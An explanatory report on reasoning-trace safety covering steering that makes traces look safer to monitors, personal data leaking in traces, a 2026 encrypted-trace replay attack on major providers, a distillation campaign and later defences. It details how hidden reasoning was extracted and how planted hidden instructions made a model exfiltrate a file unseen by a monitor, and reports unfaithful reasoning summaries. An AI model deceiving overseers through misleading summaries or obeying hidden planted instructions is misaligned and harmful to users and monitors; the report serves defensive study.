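Jiang and colleagues trained models on SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 examples of safe reasoning. To build it, they took 50,000 instructions, both harmful and harmless, and had a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 respond to each one five times. They kept an instruction only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random.

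Training on it produced moderate safety gains. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the share of safe responses, with trace and answer judged together, rose from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak. The model largely kept its ability on six maths and coding tests. Three scores barely changed, including that on the coding test LiveCodeBench, which went from 39.3% to 39.6%. Two other coding scores rose, from 39.0% to 63.4% and from 38.9% to 49.7%, and the score on a maths competition fell from 40.0% to 33.3%.

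The researchers also trained the model on safe answers from GPT-3.5 to the same instructions, without any reasoning. Safe responses rose to more than 95% on both tests, but the LiveCodeBench score fell sharply to 14.5%. Training on the reasoning examples largely preserved the model's ability but improved safety much less.

Skipping the trace was even more effective. When Jiang and colleagues forced the same model to begin with an empty trace, 99.7% of its StrongREJECT responses were safe, with no extra training. Part of the improvement is automatic, since an empty trace can't be unsafe. Skipping the trace also gives up the benefit of reasoning, so it would suit a service only if it could tell which requests didn't need reasoning.

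In *Chain of Risk*, Li and colleagues changed the model's activations instead of its training. For each of their 20 safety principles, they averaged the activations for safe examples and for unsafe ones, then computed the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. They applied this correction as the model finished reading the prompt:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[g_k > \delta]\, v_k, \qquad g_k = \lVert h - \mu_k^{\text{safe}} \rVert - \lVert h - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert$$

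Here $h$ is the model's activations, $v_k$ is the direction for principle $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The two averages are $\mu_k^{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}$, and $g_k$ is large when $h$ is closer to $\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}$. The method adds a direction only if $g_k$ exceeds the margin $\delta$. Applying all 20 directions to every prompt worked much worse.

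The first two columns of figures below show results on about 2,000 held-out prompts. The last column follows from the others. If a model gives 161 unsafe answers and writes only 54 unsafe traces, at least 107 of those answers must follow a trace that looked safe.

| Model | Unsafe traces, before and after | Unsafe answers, before and after | Minimum number of unsafe answers behind safe traces, before and after |
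|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 36 → 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 6 → 6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 0 → 107 |

The method worked best on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where traces and answers improved together and the model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general tests. MiMo lost more of its ability, and its traces improved far more than its answers, so a monitor that read only the traces would have missed at least two thirds of the remaining unsafe answers.

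This result came from steering rather than training, and nothing suggests that MiMo was hiding its reasoning. But it shows that traces can look safer while becoming a less reliable warning of what the model will do. Neither *SafeChain* nor *Chain of Risk* tested whether a monitor could still catch misbehaviour from the improved traces. Developers could check by counting unsafe answers that follow safe-looking traces, before and after any change meant to make traces safer.

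## Personal data in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can also contain personal data, and the harm then depends mainly on who reads it. An assistant that manages someone's appointments may need to give their medication list to a doctor, but it shouldn't give it to a travel agent. Researchers call this contextual privacy, and they have tested whether models maintain it in their answers and, more recently, in their traces.

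### The Leaky Thoughts experiment

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, invented 20 people and gave each 26 personal details, such as age, address, allergies and religious beliefs. A model acts as one person's assistant in one of eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and someone asks it to share one of the details. This makes 20 × 26 × 8 = 4,160 prompts, each labeled for whether sharing is appropriate. GPT-4o-mini then searched the traces and answers for personal data.

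The instructions told the eight open reasoning models in this test to write placeholders in their traces instead of the real details, but the models almost never did. DeepSeek-R1 used at least one placeholder in 5.4% of its traces, and the others did so in about 1% or less. Real data appeared in 19.1% of traces from the model s1 and in 78.0% of those from its successor, s1.1. For the other six models, the figure was around half. Both s1 and s1.1 are versions of the same Qwen model, so later training seems to make a large difference.

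To find out why this happens, the researchers read 100 leaking traces and 100 leaking answers. About three quarters of the leaks in the traces were simple recall. A model asked for the user's age, for example, tends to write it down before considering whether to share it.

Answers leaked for more varied reasons. The most common, at 39.8%, was that the model misjudged what the situation called for. In other cases it treated a detail as less sensitive than the rest, or assumed that anyone who asked could be trusted. In 9.4% of cases, reasoning spilled into the answer. When someone booking a restaurant table asked for the user's age, DeepSeek-R1 correctly used a placeholder in its trace and refused in its answer. It then began reasoning again, wrote that the user was 41, and refused a second time. The researchers searched all the answers for phrases that typically open a trace and found spillover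 in 5.6% of them on average, and in 26.4% of those from s1.

An attacker can also try to extract the reasoning trace. In 24.7% of cases on average, a simple attack on the trace revealed at least one personal detail that a similar attack on the model's instructions did not.

When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score for answers improved by 9.9 percentage points on average, but the share of traces with private data rose by 12.4 points. Two of the models also shared fewer of the details they should have shared.

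The researchers then tried cleaning the traces. They stopped each model at the end of its trace, replaced every personal detail with a placeholder, and let the model continue to its answer. On average, the privacy score for answers rose by only 3.1 points, while the share of appropriate details that the models gave out fell by 8.1. The placeholders seem to have made some models less likely to share any details. Answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did not become more private. In a separate test, the researchers changed a detail in the trace but not in the prompt, and these two models mostly repeated the version from the prompt, which cleaning the trace can't prevent.

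### Other people's records

In *Leaky Thoughts*, the data belongs to the person the assistant works for. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether models protect data about third parties. The sovereign LLM is Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model. Countries and public bodies are interested in such models partly because they can run them under their own control.

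In each test, the model works for an organisation such as a hospital, tax office or health insurer. Its instructions contain the records of three invented people and a rule that it may give personal data only to the person concerned. A logged-in user then asks for something from another person's record. None of the 630 requests uses a jailbreak. Some are direct, while others ask the model to correct a wrong detail or to translate, summarise or export records.

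The table shows results for seven models with thinking switched on. Total exposure is the share of complete replies with a leak in the trace, the answer or both. It can differ by a point from the sum of the other two columns because of rounding.

| Model | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
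| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |

The rate of leaks that appeared only in the reasoning trace ranged from 3% to 49%. Olmo 3.1 32B Think leaked almost no protected records in its answers, but half of its replies contained them, almost always in the trace.

Thinking can seem to improve privacy while exposing more data. With thinking on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked data fell from 55% to 42%, but the data appeared somewhere in the output in 65% of cases, more often than with thinking off. For Apertus 8B, both measures rose, with answer leaks increasing from 69% to 79%.

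Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate overall, but when users asked yes-or-no questions about somebody else's record, 36% of its traces contained the record although the answer was only one word. For the other six models in the table, the figure was between 58% and 87%. Some models also restated records when nobody had asked about them. Olmo 3 7B Think did so in 32% of its replies to a question about the deadline for a form.

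A person can sometimes learn a secret from a refusal without seeing the trace, and a count of leaked names and numbers would miss this kind of leak. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether other people had a mental-health diagnosis. With thinking on, the model refused to answer for 75% of those who had a psychiatric diagnosis but 25% of those who didn't, and told the user "no" for most of the rest. It had looked at the diagnosis in its trace before deciding whether to refuse.

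### Working out total exposure

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent doing an ordinary task with several tools will put together a sensitive fact that no single tool reveals, even though nobody asked for private information. In the paper's example, an employee asks for an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a web search about non-compete agreements. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job, and mentions this in a report that goes to the employee's manager.

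The researchers built 1,000 such tasks and ran four models on them with reasoning switched on. They counted a leak if the text stated the sensitive conclusion or clearly implied it, and judged the trace and the answer separately. The 4,000 results divide as follows:

| | Leak in the answer | No leak in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Leak in the trace** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **No leak in the trace** | 402 | 303 |

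Three rates follow from these counts:

$$\text{answer leak rate} = \frac{2855 + 402}{4000} = 81.4\%$$

$$\text{trace-only rate} = \frac{440}{4000} = 11.0\%$$

$$\text{total exposure} = \frac{2855 + 402 + 440}{4000} = 92.4\%$$

Total exposure is the answer leak rate plus the share of cases with a leak only in the trace. The leak rates for answers (81.4%) and traces (82.4%) can't be added together, because the 2,855 cases with a leak in both would count twice.

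Of the 743 answers with no leak, 440 (59%) had a trace that revealed the conclusion. Of the 705 traces with no leak, 402 (57%) came with an answer that leaked. A filter that checks only the answers or only the traces therefore misses hundreds of leaks.

With reasoning off, the same four models leaked in 89.4% of their answers. Reasoning therefore reduced answer leaks by 8 points but raised total exposure by 3, the same pattern as in Qwen3 8B.

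These rates are high partly because the researchers designed every task to contain something sensitive, and they don't claim to measure how often such leaks happen in real use. The trace figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash may be too low, because the researchers were probably judging summaries instead of full traces. Its traces leaked in 67.7% of cases, compared with 82% to 90% for the other three models.

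### When a trace-only leak matters

If an assistant writes its user's age in a trace that only the user can see, nobody learns anything new. In the tests by Otroshi Shahreza, however, the reader is the person who must not see the data, so displaying the trace breaks the confidentiality rule. A hospital that runs an open-weight model and shows patients its reasoning would have this problem even if the model refused every request in its final answers.

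Other people may still read a trace that is hidden from users. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, point out that companies often log traces, inspect them in developer dashboards or store them in analytics systems. An employee with access to the logs, or an intruder, could then find personal details that never appeared in an answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) also reports credentials in the hidden reasoning of sessions that people had posted online.

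Some services feed a model's earlier reasoning back to it during a longer conversation, so the model may repeat personal data from an earlier trace. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by showing models a conversation in which only an earlier trace still contained the protected record. When the user asked what the model had found, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 cases, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The other four models never did. The risk was small for most models, but deleting a record from the instructions can leave a copy in the trace. An agent that receives another agent's full output, including the trace, could pass data on in the same way.

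Agents can also leak data in the messages they send each other. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that reasoning versions of Qwen generally disclosed more this way than non-reasoning versions, although results for the 4-billion-parameter models suggest that reasoning isn't the only cause. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), about a fifth of the agent runs that leaked data did so only in the trace, where a filter on the final answer would have missed it.

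### Telling or training models to leave data out

The easiest safeguard is an instruction, but there is little good evidence that short ones work. The models in *Leaky Thoughts* mostly ignored the request to use placeholders for personal data. Otroshi Shahreza added a line telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning, but leaks that appeared only in the reasoning trace didn't fall significantly in any of the seven models tested. In Olmo 3 7B Think, they rose from 13% to 17%.

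Das and colleagues tried a much longer instruction on five open models and compared it with fine-tuning on 350 examples of reasoning that avoids personal data. They conclude that stronger models benefit most from instructions and weaker ones from training. That conclusion depends on privacy scores assigned by GPT-4o-mini. They also measured the share of words in each trace that repeated personal data, and by that measure, training did better in four of the five models. In gpt-oss-20b, training cut the share from 5.0% to 0.06%, while the instruction raised it slightly, to 5.8%. The figure for the fifth model, QwQ-32B, must contain an error, because it implies a share below zero after training. GPT-4o-mini also scored usefulness, which neither method reduced by more than about 3 points out of 100.

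The poor results with instructions fit the earlier evidence that models have little control over their traces. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, therefore trained models to follow instructions while reasoning. The training examples, which didn't mention privacy, were maths problems with traces rewritten to follow an instruction, such as to reason in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. This made the models worse at following instructions in their answers, so the researchers added two small sets of weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and switched between them when the trace ended.

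Overall privacy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of six models and two privacy benchmarks. The largest gain was 51.9 points, for Qwen3 14B in a test where the model guards information with a password. Its privacy score for traces, which is 100% minus the leak rate, rose from 11.8% to 90.0%. It also became better at releasing the information to users who gave the right password. The exception was the smallest model, which leaked more than before on the password test.

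The method lowered all six models' scores on maths problems by 14 to 19 points, with Qwen3 14B falling from 45.0% to 28.0%. The researchers think a larger training set might reduce the loss. They looked only for exact copies of the private text, so a trace that described someone's illness in other words would not have counted as a leak.

*SALT* (2025) steers the model's activations away from a direction associated with leaks, so the model doesn't need retraining. As with activation capping, only whoever runs the model can use this method.

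### Filters and limits on access

A service can also scan the trace before it displays or stores it. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, compared several detectors on text from six models that had been given invented personal data. Their main score is a weighted average of the F1 scores for different kinds of data:

$$F1_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, F1_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

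Here $F1_k$ is the detector's score for data of kind $k$. The weight $w_k$ is 1 for mild data such as names, 3 for data such as phone numbers, and 9 for credit card and social security numbers. If card numbers and names were the only two kinds, a detector that scored 1 on card numbers and 0.5 on names would get (9 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.95 overall, so missing some names lowers the score only slightly.

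No detector was best for every model. Claude Opus, acting as a judge, scored above 0.99 on text from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.26 on text from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. GLiNER2, a small specialised model, had the best average, 0.84. On DeepSeek-R1, simple rules that match patterns such as the @ in an email address did best, but scored only 0.64. The researchers suspect that long reasoning puts personal data into forms and contexts that detectors don't recognise. A service would need to test a detector on its own model's traces before relying on it.

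Such filters look for names and numbers, so they are poorly suited to leaks in which the secret is a conclusion. Qiao and colleagues studied leaks of this kind and tested three instructions that told the agent to disclose only what the task, the context or privacy law allowed. With reasoning on, the most effective instruction reduced answer leaks from 81.4% to 69.8%, but task completion also fell, from 97.9% to 94.2%. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which cut its answer leaks from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 tasks with reasoning off. They scored these safeguards only on final answers, so it is unknown whether the instructions made the traces safer.

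The most dependable protection is to keep the data away from the model. Ordinary software can check who has logged in and load only that person's record, so the model has no one else's record to copy. Some assistants need sensitive data for part of their work. For these, a 2024 design called AirGapAgent restricts the model to data relevant to the current task, so an assistant booking a restaurant table would never see the medication list. The design wouldn't prevent the leaks in Qiao and colleagues' tests, because the agent needs every source for its task and the sensitive conclusion comes from combining them.

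## The 2026 flaw that exposed encrypted reasoning

In August 2026, Alexander Panfilov and seven colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that outsiders had been able to read hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their method combined a simple jailbreak of a weaker model with a mistake in how the providers handled encrypted traces, and it needed no persona or imagined model. OpenAI later announced that somebody had used a similar method on a large scale against its models in July.

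### Why customers hold reasoning they can't read

A language model keeps no memory between requests. To continue a conversation, the customer's program resends the earlier messages, and the model reads them from the start. During a long coding task, the model also benefits from seeing its earlier reasoning, so someone has to store that reasoning between requests.

The three providers left storing the trace to the customer, which saved them the cost of doing it themselves. Their services returned the trace with the answer as a block of encrypted text, and the customer's program sent the block back with the next request. Suppose the family assistant gives Maya its notes about Saturday in a sealed envelope, so that she can't read them, and asks her to bring the envelope back with her next question.

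The encryption also had to stop customers from altering a trace, since a model treats its earlier reasoning as its own. Authenticated encryption does both jobs. Leaving out a one-time number that each encryption also uses, it works like this:

$$(c, \tau) = \text{Enc}_K(m, a)$$

Here $m$ is the trace, $K$ is the provider's secret key, $c$ is the encrypted text, and $a$ is accompanying information that needn't be secret, such as a customer number. The tag $\tau$ lets the provider detect changes to $c$ or $a$. When a block comes back, the provider checks the tag and rejects the block if either has changed.

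### One key for every conversation

None of the providers had described its cryptography in detail, so the researchers worked out what they could from how the services behaved. Each provider appeared to use one key for all its blocks, and nothing in the encrypted data tied a block to a particular conversation or customer. A service would accept a block in a new conversation, from a different customer and often for a different model.

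Some of this flexibility was useful, since a customer could switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation, or shorten the history, without losing the reasoning. But any model that accepted a block could read its contents. The providers had trained their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but their weaker models often lacked this training. An attacker could therefore give the stronger model's block to a weaker model and get it to write out the contents. Training the stronger model to refuse more firmly would not have helped, because the attacker never asked it to reveal its reasoning.

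Every Gemini model tested accepted blocks from every other Gemini model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from earlier generations, but the earlier models rejected blocks from GPT-5.6. Anthropic's models accepted each other's blocks, except that no other Claude model accepted blocks from Claude Fable 5. That exception suggests that Anthropic could already restrict a block to one model.

The researchers estimate that recovering 10,000 traces of about 12,000 tokens each would have cost around $720 at the prices of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. Recovering text from OpenAI's weaker model was harder and often took several attempts.

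The cryptographer Matthew Green had published part of this on 29 May 2026, showing that customers could reuse blocks out of order and in other conversations. According to Green, the providers didn't accept that replaying blocks had security implications. Panfilov and colleagues extended his finding to other customers' blocks and other models. All the providers acknowledged the team's report, and the attacks then stopped working.

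The obvious fix is to identify the customer and the conversation in $a$, so that the block fails authentication in any other account or conversation. A provider can also include the preceding messages, but then legitimate edits to the history would invalidate the block. Storing traces on the provider's own servers would avoid portable blocks altogether, though it would require more storage and a more complicated service.

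However a model's earlier reasoning is encrypted, the model has to read it in order to use it, so someone may still persuade the model to repeat it within the original conversation. OpenAI's later protections also cover this kind of extraction. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) reports that the success rate of such attempts in an internal OpenAI test fell from 54.0% to 0.2% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

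### Was the recovered text genuine?

A weaker model might have made up plausible reasoning instead of copying what was in the block. The researchers had no original traces to check against, so they compared lengths. They gave each model 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and noted how many reasoning tokens the service reported. They then recovered each trace and used the same model's service to count its tokens. For most problems, the two counts were close.

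If the service reports 2,000 reasoning tokens and the recovered text has 1,960, the text is very unlikely to be a short summary. It could still be a paraphrase or contain mistakes that don't change the length. The check also assumes that the reported counts are exact, which the researchers think is reasonable because customers pay by the token. They acknowledge that they can't verify the text word for word.

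The researchers' search for private data provides better evidence. In public sessions from real users, they recovered 704 private items, 640 of which also appeared in the visible conversation. In the paper's main illustration, the weaker model receives the encrypted block without the conversation it came from. If the researchers did the same with the public sessions, the model could hardly have guessed hundreds of matching names, passwords and keys.

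The other 64 items are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that some came from a model's memory of earlier sessions, and that users deleted others from the visible text before publishing. The weaker model could also have invented some of the 64 by mistake, since an invented password would be missing from the conversation too.

### Passwords in published sessions

Developers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents so that others can study or repeat the work. The researchers collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. The sessions contained 315,320 encrypted blocks. The researchers recovered the text and had a language model search it for private information. The model found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that let a program use an online service.

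Many of the personal details are fictional, because some sessions came from benchmarks that give an agent an invented identity. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was booking a flight for the fictional Alex Green and went over Green's passport and payment card in its reasoning. The credentials are more worrying, because sessions from real users contained 126 of them: 62 distinct API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

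Only 1,028 blocks, or 0.3%, contained anything private. But sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 328 sessions (4.9%) had at least one leak. These rates describe the sessions the researchers happened to find. The researchers expect unpublished company records to contain more private information, since people usually publish their less sensitive work.

Attempts to remove secrets repeatedly caused leaks. One user asked an agent running GPT-5.2 Codex to prepare some code for publication, and the agent listed the live keys in its hidden reasoning while working out what to delete. The models in *Leaky Thoughts* did much the same when they wrote down a person's age before considering whether to share it. But here the user couldn't see the keys in the encrypted reasoning, and could publish them even after checking every visible line of the record.

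Nobody could edit a secret out of an encrypted block, so the only safe option was to delete the whole block. The researchers recommend doing this before sharing any session in which the agent saw private information. They deleted the secrets they had recovered and shared their findings with Microsoft, Hugging Face and the model providers. The repairs stop others from using the same method now, but someone may have copied a secret earlier, so a developer who published a key this way would still need to replace it.

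The flaw also let an attacker plant an instruction in the hidden reasoning of a shared session, because services accepted other people's blocks. Anyone who continued the session would pass the instruction to the model without seeing it. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a script to edit a presentation as asked, but the script also uploaded the file to an outside address. A person reading the script could have noticed the upload, but a monitor checking the conversation for suspicious instructions would have found none.

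### Harmful detail behind a harmless answer

Open-weight models sometimes write harmful material in their reasoning traces and then give a safe answer. The flaw let the researchers check whether a closed model did the same. They adapted a question about car theft from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and put it to Claude Opus 4.8. The final answer advised manufacturers on making cars harder to steal, but the recovered trace discussed which cars thieves had found easy to steal and why.

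A filter that checked only the answer would not have flagged anything. But this is one example from one model, and the researchers worded the question to draw out long reasoning. It can't show how often closed models do this with ordinary harmful requests, or whether Opus 4.8 would reason as freely about a weapon. The printed excerpt mostly lists weaknesses that were already well known, such as missing engine immobilisers, so it is also weak evidence that hidden reasoning gives an attacker something new.

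The request resembled Maya's request to think privately and reply only with a time. Its wording alone revealed no reasoning, and the researchers could read the trace only by exploiting the flaw in the encrypted blocks.

While reading the recovered text, the researchers also found that some of the reasoning summaries shown to customers were misleading. For one competition geometry problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning describes an orderly calculation with triangles. The recovered trace begins by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, before any attempt to solve it. A customer who trusted the summary would have thought that the model had worked the answer out. The researchers report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but don't give a rate.

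### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* announced that the company had stopped an organised attempt to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI considers the activity consistent with adversarial distillation, its term for systematic, unauthorised distillation.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to write it out. OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. The activity grew, and on 24 and 25 July, 16,000 requests from 4,000 users fitted the pattern of an extraction attempt. By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day.

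OpenAI hasn't published how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded or how much reasoning the attackers obtained, and a single trace may have taken several requests. Even a few thousand successful extractions could have had some value to a competitor, though. In an experiment that Panfilov and colleagues cite, other researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions and reconstructed approximate reasoning from its answers and summaries. A small Qwen model trained on the reconstructions scored 76.0% on a maths test, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone. Genuine traces would probably help at least as much as the reconstructions.

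OpenAI stresses that the operators didn't break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. That is consistent with how the flaw worked, since OpenAI's own service decrypted the reasoning. But an attacker could read another customer's reasoning without that access, using only a block from a published session.

OpenAI fixed the flaw by stopping users from moving encrypted reasoning into another conversation to decrypt it. It also banned the offending accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring. Johnson doesn't date the fix, but he reports that outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar vulnerability in August. If that vulnerability still worked then, OpenAI ended the campaign in July before it had fully fixed the flaw.

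| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Matthew Green shows that customers can reuse encrypted blocks |
| 1 July | OpenAI first notices low-level activity |
| Early July | Panfilov and colleagues test the three providers |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |
| 24–25 July | 4,000 users send 16,000 matching requests |
| 28 July | OpenAI ends the campaign |
| August | Panfilov and colleagues publish their paper |
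| 30 September | OpenAI makes the campaign public |

Green's findings had been public for a month when the activity began, so several groups could have had the same idea. The tests by Panfilov and colleagues also took place in early July, and OpenAI may have counted some research among the suspicious activity. The company says it is unclear whether all the activity was connected.

### The accusation against Moonshot AI

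OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is plausible, because published evidence can help attackers avoid detection, but without it nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim.

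Anthropic gave outsiders a little more information when it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation in February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists the kinds of evidence behind Anthropic's attribution, including internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The list isn't proof either, but other providers can use it to decide what to compare with their own records.

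CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but Johnson's article includes no reply. Moonshot had earlier responded to a different charge: on 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, the head of its business division, denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its progress to original architecture work, according to *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026). The same article reports that Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised K3 but thought that distillation couldn't explain its performance. Two days later, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objections that earlier American claims about K3 lacked evidence.

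On 9 September, China's commerce ministry also rejected wider US allegations of distillation as groundless in fact and law, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry was not responding to OpenAI's accusation, which was published three weeks later.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the busiest part of the campaign, so reasoning extracted at the peak can't have gone into that release. It could have gone into a later model, and reasoning extracted during the smaller amount of activity in early July could have gone into K3.

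Panfilov and colleagues found a different hint, this one of a connection between Kimi K3 and Anthropic's models. When they started K3's reasoning with a short piece of recovered reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, K3's style moved towards Claude's, and some of its answers were almost identical. K3 might respond this way because Moonshot trained it on Claude's hidden reasoning. It might also have learned Claude's style from the many ordinary Claude answers on the web, or simply have continued in the style it was given. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, told The Stack, in *Stolen valor*, that there was "no proof" and that the finding needed many caveats.

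## How OpenAI and Anthropic now protect reasoning, and at what cost

Fixing the encryption flaw closed one route to hidden traces. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added protections against other routes and published some results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* appeared on 12 October 2026, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November, three days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies report that extraction has become much harder, but the protections have some drawbacks for developers and users. Research from September suggests that a competitor sometimes doesn't need the exact trace.

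### What a full trace teaches another model

Customers already get summaries, so the extra protection is worthwhile only if another model can learn more from full traces than from summaries. OpenAI tested this, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. A teacher model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one student model on the teacher's full traces and an identical one on the summaries a user would see. Both students then had light reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

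The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests. The budget limits how much a student can write, counted in weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
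| SEC-bench Pro | Before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, full traces were better on both tests. Reinforcement learning widened the gap on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8.

With the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better than the one trained on full traces. The second student may have learned to reason at length, and so lost more when it had to stop early. The scores alone can't confirm this, but they show that the value of a full trace depends on how much the student can write.

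Both companies have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their models cheaply, but they also argue that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards that the original developer built around them. Anthropic, for example, accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. OpenAI's experiment supports part of this argument. Although the teacher did defensive work, its full traces gave the student an advantage on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. The experiment doesn't test whether companies that distil models release them without adequate safeguards.

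### Declining to reveal reasoning, and catching leaks

As a first protection, OpenAI trains its models to recognise and decline requests for their hidden reasoning, using attacks that worked in the past as examples. The models should still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. If Maya asks the family assistant why it suggested lasagne, it should tell her that eight people are coming and one of them doesn't eat fish, but it should decline if she asks it to copy out its private notes on the menu.

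It is less clear how such training should treat relocated reasoning, where the model works through the problem in its visible answer. Luo and colleagues obtained useful reasoning this way without copying any hidden text, but a student stuck on a maths problem also wants a step-by-step answer.

As a second check, one classifier examines the user's input for extraction attempts, and another examines the output for leaked reasoning. Unlike classifiers that screen for weapons instructions, these apply even when the leaked text is about a harmless topic, such as cooking.

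OpenAI's output check also covers tool calls, the requests that a model sends to outside software. Suppose the assistant can use a small program that Maya wrote to look up bus times. The assistant doesn't mention the party in its answer, but it puts a page of its reasoning in the field for the bus stop's name. Maya's program receives that page, so a check on the answer alone would miss the leak.

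Anthropic uses two stages of classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the classifiers covered at least five Claude models by mid-October, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

### Tying a trace to its conversation

The encryption flaw existed because a service would accept a block of encrypted reasoning outside its original conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept a block only in its original conversation, and only if nothing before it has been changed.

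Anthropic's developer support page *Preserved thinking* explains that, even within one conversation, a user could edit earlier messages to get Claude to print its decrypted reasoning. The service therefore checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same messages, tools and standing instructions that produced it.

In the surprise-party example, the assistant now writes the preceding conversation on the outside of Maya's sealed envelope. If she changes her first question and returns the envelope, the assistant won't open it. She can still add new questions, because these come after the envelope.

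When there is a mismatch, OpenAI's service discards all the reasoning after the edited message and continues. Anthropic's service returns an error by default, but a developer can choose to have it remove the affected blocks and continue.

Anthropic introduced the check gradually. It applies to everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the developer interface, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them.

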